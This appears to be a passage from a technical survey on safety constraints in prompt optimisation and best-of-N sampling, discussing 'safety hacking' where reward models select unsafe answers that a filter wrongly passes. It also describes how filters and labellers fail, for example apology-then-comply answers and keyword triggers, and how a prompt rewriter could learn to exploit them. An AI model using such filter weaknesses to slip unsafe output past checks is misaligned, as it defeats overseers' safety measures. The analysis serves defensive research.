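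With so few rewrites, random selection can waste much of the budget. The proportion of infeasible parents settles near its average over thousands of generations, but it may be far from that average in a six-round search. CRISP is more predictable because it selects up to one feasible and one infeasible parent per round. CAPO's random draw also lets infeasible prompts become parents, though Dong and colleagues mention neither stochastic ranking nor the epsilon method in their review of earlier work.

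A shrinking tolerance is also hard to fit into six rounds. If it starts at 0.10 and falls to zero in three equal steps, its values are 0.10, 0.067, 0.033 and 0. C leads the six-prompt pool only at tolerances from 0.073 to just under 0.10, so it never comes first with this schedule.

A fair test would run the same prompt search using Deb's rules, stochastic ranking and a shrinking tolerance separately, give each method the same number of model calls, and record the ancestors of each final prompt. If the best feasible prompts rarely descend from infeasible parents that Deb's rules would have discarded, stochastic ranking and the shrinking tolerance aren't worth the added complexity.

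### Noisy scores and coarse steps

The benchmark functions return the same value every time, but a prompt's scores vary with the test requests. Suppose a search requires a refusal score of at least 0.90 on 60 harmful requests, the number SoS used in its search. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.87 would pass about a third of the time, so a strict threshold is already somewhat random for prompts near it. This randomness, unlike that of stochastic ranking, mostly benefits near misses, since a prompt like F would almost never pass.

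A tolerance smaller than one refusal in 60 has the same effect as zero. Tolerances from 0.10 to 0 therefore give only seven distinct settings, from a shortfall of six refusals to no shortfall. Takahama and Sakai prove that their method approaches the best feasible solution as the tolerance shrinks, but the proof assumes that scores vary continuously. A fixed pool doesn't need such a proof, because the ranking becomes strict once the tolerance is below one refusal.

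Some of the reported advantages are also too small to matter for prompts. On one of the four equality-constrained functions, the median results of the two methods were 5,126.497 and 5,127.372, a difference of about 0.02%. A task test with 50 examples can't detect a difference that small.

### Surviving as a parent and being deployed

Both methods relax the constraint only to improve the search, and the final answer is meant to be feasible. However, stochastic ranking can put an infeasible candidate first in the last generation, so Runarsson and Yao count only feasible solutions in their results. Similarly, F can be a parent in any round of a prompt search, but the developer should choose the final prompt only from those that meet the full minimum.

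Like CAPO's ranking, a relaxed ranking can push feasible prompts out of the pool, so the search should save them. At a tolerance of 0.50, all six prompts count as feasible and the task score alone ranks them. A and B, the only two that meet the final minimum of 0.90, come last. A search that kept the top four would discard both and might end with no feasible prompt.

Keeping an unsafe prompt in the search carries some risk. With F, the model failed to refuse 84 of the 150 harmful requests, so each test can produce dozens of harmful answers that the developer has to store safely or delete. If the model is an agent that can send messages or change files, the tests should use simulated tools. A descendant of F might also pass the refusal test but still contain wording that makes the model less likely to refuse kinds of harmful requests the test doesn't cover.

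Agents that edit their own instructions need more care, because the version that survives a round is often already in use. Tolerating a violation would then leave an unsafe prompt in use until a later edit repaired it. The developer can avoid this by running the search on a separate copy of the agent and replacing the live instructions only with a version that meets the full minimum.

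## Constrained best-of-N: a threshold on an imperfect safety score

Stochastic ranking and the epsilon method deliberately let infeasible prompts survive. An infeasible prompt can also survive because the model that judges safety makes a mistake. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies such mistakes in a related problem, where a system chooses among several answers to one request instead of among prompts.

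In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model, trained to estimate quality, picks the best. Constrained best-of-N first discards every answer whose safety score is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest estimated reward, or no answer if none remain. This is the minimum-refusal-rate rule applied to single answers.

Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. This can happen without an attacker when the filter mistakenly passes unsafe answers and the reward model happens to score those answers highly.

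### One false pass among many candidates

Suppose 1% of sampled answers are unsafe but pass the filter by mistake. The chance that at least one of these false passes is among N answers is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for one answer, 38% for 48 and 63% for 100. (A default CAPO run writes at most 48 new prompts.)

The system returns a false pass only if the reward model ranks it above every other passing answer. Suppose 1% of answers are false passes and the other 99% are safe and pass. If the reward model's ranking is unrelated to safety, every answer is equally likely to come first, so the chance of returning an unsafe one stays at 1% however many the system samples. If false passes always rank last, the system almost never returns one. If they always rank first, it returns one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 63% of the time with 100 answers.

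The last case is a particular concern on harmful requests for two reasons. A reward model that rewards helpfulness may score detailed instructions above a refusal. Its errors may also vary more on unsafe answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours overestimates. Selecting overestimated answers is a problem even without a filter. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality typically rises at first as a system samples more answers, then falls as it increasingly selects answers that the reward model overrates.

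The theory makes this precise. For some reward level t, let a be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance of safety hacking is at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N,

because the system must return an unsafe answer if at least one scores above t and no safe one does. If no safe answer ever scores above t and b is 0.01, this is the 63% calculated above for 100 answers.

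Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if false passes have the heavier upper tail, meaning that they dominate at very high rewards. A more accurate filter may only delay this. If one answer in 10,000 is a false pass and false passes always rank first, 10,000 samples again give a 63% chance of returning one, even though the filter's average error is tiny.

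### Toy and language-model experiments

In their toy problem, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the other 60% are unsafe and rejected. The safe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.8, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe answers that pass have a true reward of only 0.2, but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.0. Among runs that returned an answer, the share that returned an unsafe one rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors had the same standard deviation in both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 samples.

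The effect is much weaker with fewer samples. With 48 answers and the original settings, the calculated chance of returning a false pass is about 8%, although at least one false pass is present 38% of the time. Picking at random from the answers that pass would return a false pass 2.5% of the time.

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 and used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to determine which were actually unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256, but with another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

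The answers, filter decisions and safety labels were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the reward models. With 256 samples, 1.6% of the time the system had only unsafe answers to choose from in both runs. It chose an unsafe answer over an available safe one 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so the absolute rates are less certain than the comparison between the reward models.

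A second filter, ShieldGemma, gave a smaller rise with Beaver, from 12.1% to 14.8%. These rates leave out the cases where nothing passed, which fell from 14.2% to 1.3% as the number of samples grew. If those cases count as safe, the share of all requests that received an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%. Extra samples therefore led to more unsafe answers, both by producing an answer where there would have been none and by adding unsafe answers that the reward model could rank highest.

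### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues' alternative, constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes), keeps the filter but doesn't always return the top answer. It adapts a method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) to the answers that pass. First it clips their rewards to a fixed range, so that one extreme estimate can't dominate. It then gives each answer the weight

max(0, (clipped reward − λ) / β),

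and draws one answer at random in proportion to the weights. Here λ is a cutoff chosen to make the average weight 1, not CAPO's multiplier, and β controls how cautious the choice is.

Suppose three answers pass the safety threshold, with rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Best-of-N always returns the third. With β = 1, cPes returns them with probabilities of 20%, 33% and 47%. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are 0%, 17% and 83%, so a small β makes cPes behave much like best-of-N.

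If no candidate passes, cPes returns a fallback chosen in advance, such as declining to answer. If it returned the least unsafe candidate instead, it would be giving an answer that had failed the filter.

The method limits how much the reward model can favour false passes, however many answers the system samples. In the toy problem with β = 1, the published formula gives an upper limit of about 34% on the unsafe share. The limit tightens to 12.5% because 2.5% of passing answers are unsafe and the maximum weight is 5. The measured share was 1.5% to 2.4%.

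However, cPes can't remove the false passes, and its caution leads to more unsafe answers when the reward model ranks safe answers higher. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N.

### A weighted penalty with the same faulty score

Wachi and colleagues' toy problem suggests how a weighted penalty would perform, although they didn't test one. Suppose the system subtracts w × (1 − safety score) from each reward. Safe answers that pass have a safety score of 0.95 and false passes 0.90, so a weight of 1 separates them by only 0.05. With 8,192 samples, the best false pass typically has an estimated reward about 1.1 higher than the best safe answer, so the weight would have to exceed about 20 to rank the safe answer first. No fixed weight would be enough for every N, because the reward gap keeps growing with N but the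 penalty can't exceed w.

A penalty can do better than a threshold when an unsafe answer barely passes the threshold, but it can also do worse, because it keeps answers that the threshold would discard. The table compares one safe answer, with a safety score of 0.96 and a reward of 0.60, with three invented unsafe ones. The threshold is 0.90 and the penalty weight is 2, which gives the safe answer a penalized score of 0.52.

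| Unsafe answer | Safety score | Reward | Penalized score | Threshold returns | Penalty returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely passes | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.48 | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
| Badly misjudged | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Unsafe answer | Unsafe answer |
| Correctly flagged | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |

Neither rule helps when the filter gives a wrong score with high confidence. In the third row, the safety score is correct, but the penalty still fails because the reward is large enough to outweigh it.

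The threshold is also sensitive to small errors in the safety score near the cutoff, while the weighted penalty is sensitive to large errors anywhere. Under a threshold, an error matters only if it moves an answer across the cutoff. A threshold of 0.9 rejects a safe answer whose score falls from 0.91 to 0.89 by mistake, but it still excludes an unsafe answer whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.60. With a penalty weight of 2, the first error lowers the penalized score by only 0.04, while the second raises it by 1.0.

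How many answers score near the threshold depends on the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examined a similar filter that screens requests. Changing its threshold barely affected how many AdvBench requests got an answer, but it made a large difference on XSTest's unsafe questions, which the filter scored less confidently. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would greatly underestimate the threshold's effect.

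A one-sided penalty falls between a weighted penalty and a hard threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty only for the part of an answer's harm score above a limit. If at least one sampled answer is within the limit, a large enough penalty weight keeps the chosen answer's harm score near or below the limit. But this guarantee applies to the learned score, not to actual harm, and a harmful answer wrongly scored within the limit gets no penalty.

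Errors in the safety score can be systematic. Pandit and colleagues found that an earlier harm model reacted to keywords. For example, it marked a reply as unsafe that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. Sampling more answers doesn't help if every good answer contains the same trigger word. A harmful answer that avoids such words can also pass under either rule.

The evidence from an actual weighted penalty is mixed. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu et al.), a calibrated weight kept average harm within its limit, as measured by learned reward and harm models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same best-of-N answers, changing the weight made little difference to either helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini treating the two qualities as nearly the same, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared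 with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini did rate answers as more harmless when a larger weight steered generation token by token. The best-of-N penalty may therefore partly have improved the learned harm score without making the answers much safer.

### A budget for average risk

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) replaces the threshold on each answer with a budget for average risk. For each request, the system chooses probabilities for the candidate answers that maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected risk within the budget, then draws one answer. If no choice of probabilities fits the budget, it returns a safe fallback.

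Suppose a helpful answer has an estimated risk of 0.5, the fallback has a risk of zero and the budget allows an average risk of 0.1. The system can return the helpful answer 20% of the time, while a threshold of 0.1 would always reject it. If the filter underestimated the risk as 0.2, the share would rise to 50%, but the threshold would still reject the answer. Like a weighted penalty, the budget responds gradually to errors in the estimate and lets through some answers that the filter has correctly flagged as risky.

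Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that the budget beats any threshold on the same Llama Guard scores. They tested both on 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 existing human-labelled answers. According to the text, the best threshold selected a safe answer for 338 requests and the budget for 419. However, their table gives 392 for the strictest threshold, which matches that threshold's reported unsafe rate of 10.9%. The budget's unsafe rate was higher, at 15.5%.

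An unsafe rate of 15.5% would leave about 372 safe answers, not 419. The count probably uses the most likely answer for each request, while the rate averages over the random draw. The strictest threshold was safer by the average rate. A system could always return the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random, but then the budget would no longer limit the risk of its answers.

In theory, the budget can be adjusted for small scoring errors. If every risk score is within ε of the truth, tightening the budget by 2ε keeps the true average risk within the original limit, with one ε for the answers and one for the fallback. A badly misjudged answer would require such a large margin that few other answers could pass. When random noise was added to the scores in a test, the unsafe rate hardly changed until the noise was very large. But random noise is unrelated to what an answer says, so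 the test doesn't cover consistent mistakes, such as misjudging answers that contain certain keywords.

### What carries over to prompt search

A prompt's refusal score averages over many requests, while the filter scores each answer once. Random labelling errors partly cancel in an average, so the prompts they wrongly let through are mostly ones that only just miss the threshold. The more of these near misses a search tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes. If it independently tests ten that each have a one-in-three chance of passing, at least one will pass about 98% of the time. The search then picks the passing prompt with the highest task score, which may well be one that passed by luck.

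Confidence bounds like those in CPS and CRISP guard against this kind of luck, and so does retesting the winner on new requests. Neither corrects for a labeller that makes the same mistake every time. If a prompt makes the model apologize and then give the harmful instructions, a labeller that looks only for an opening apology will count every such answer as a refusal. Testing on more requests would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong score. To catch the error, a developer would need to have people or a different labeller check a sample of the answers.

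Selection probably favours false passes less strongly in prompt search than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, the reward model scores the same answer that the filter misjudged, so harmful detail can raise the reward directly. A prompt's task score usually comes from separate, harmless examples, so helping with a harmful request doesn't raise it. Still, wording that makes a model more willing to follow instructions may both improve its task score and reduce refusals. Among the Orthography prompts, the one with the highest task score also has the lowest refusal rate.

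The proofs don't apply directly to prompt search, because they assume that the N answers are independent samples from a fixed source, whereas a prompt search uses earlier scores to write new candidates. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such feedback could make safety hacking worse, but they didn't test this. A rewriting model that is told which answers counted as refusals could learn to write prompts that elicit the apology without the refusal. Choosing the wrong prompt would also have longer-lasting consequences than choosing the wrong answer, because the prompt affects every request until someone replaces it.
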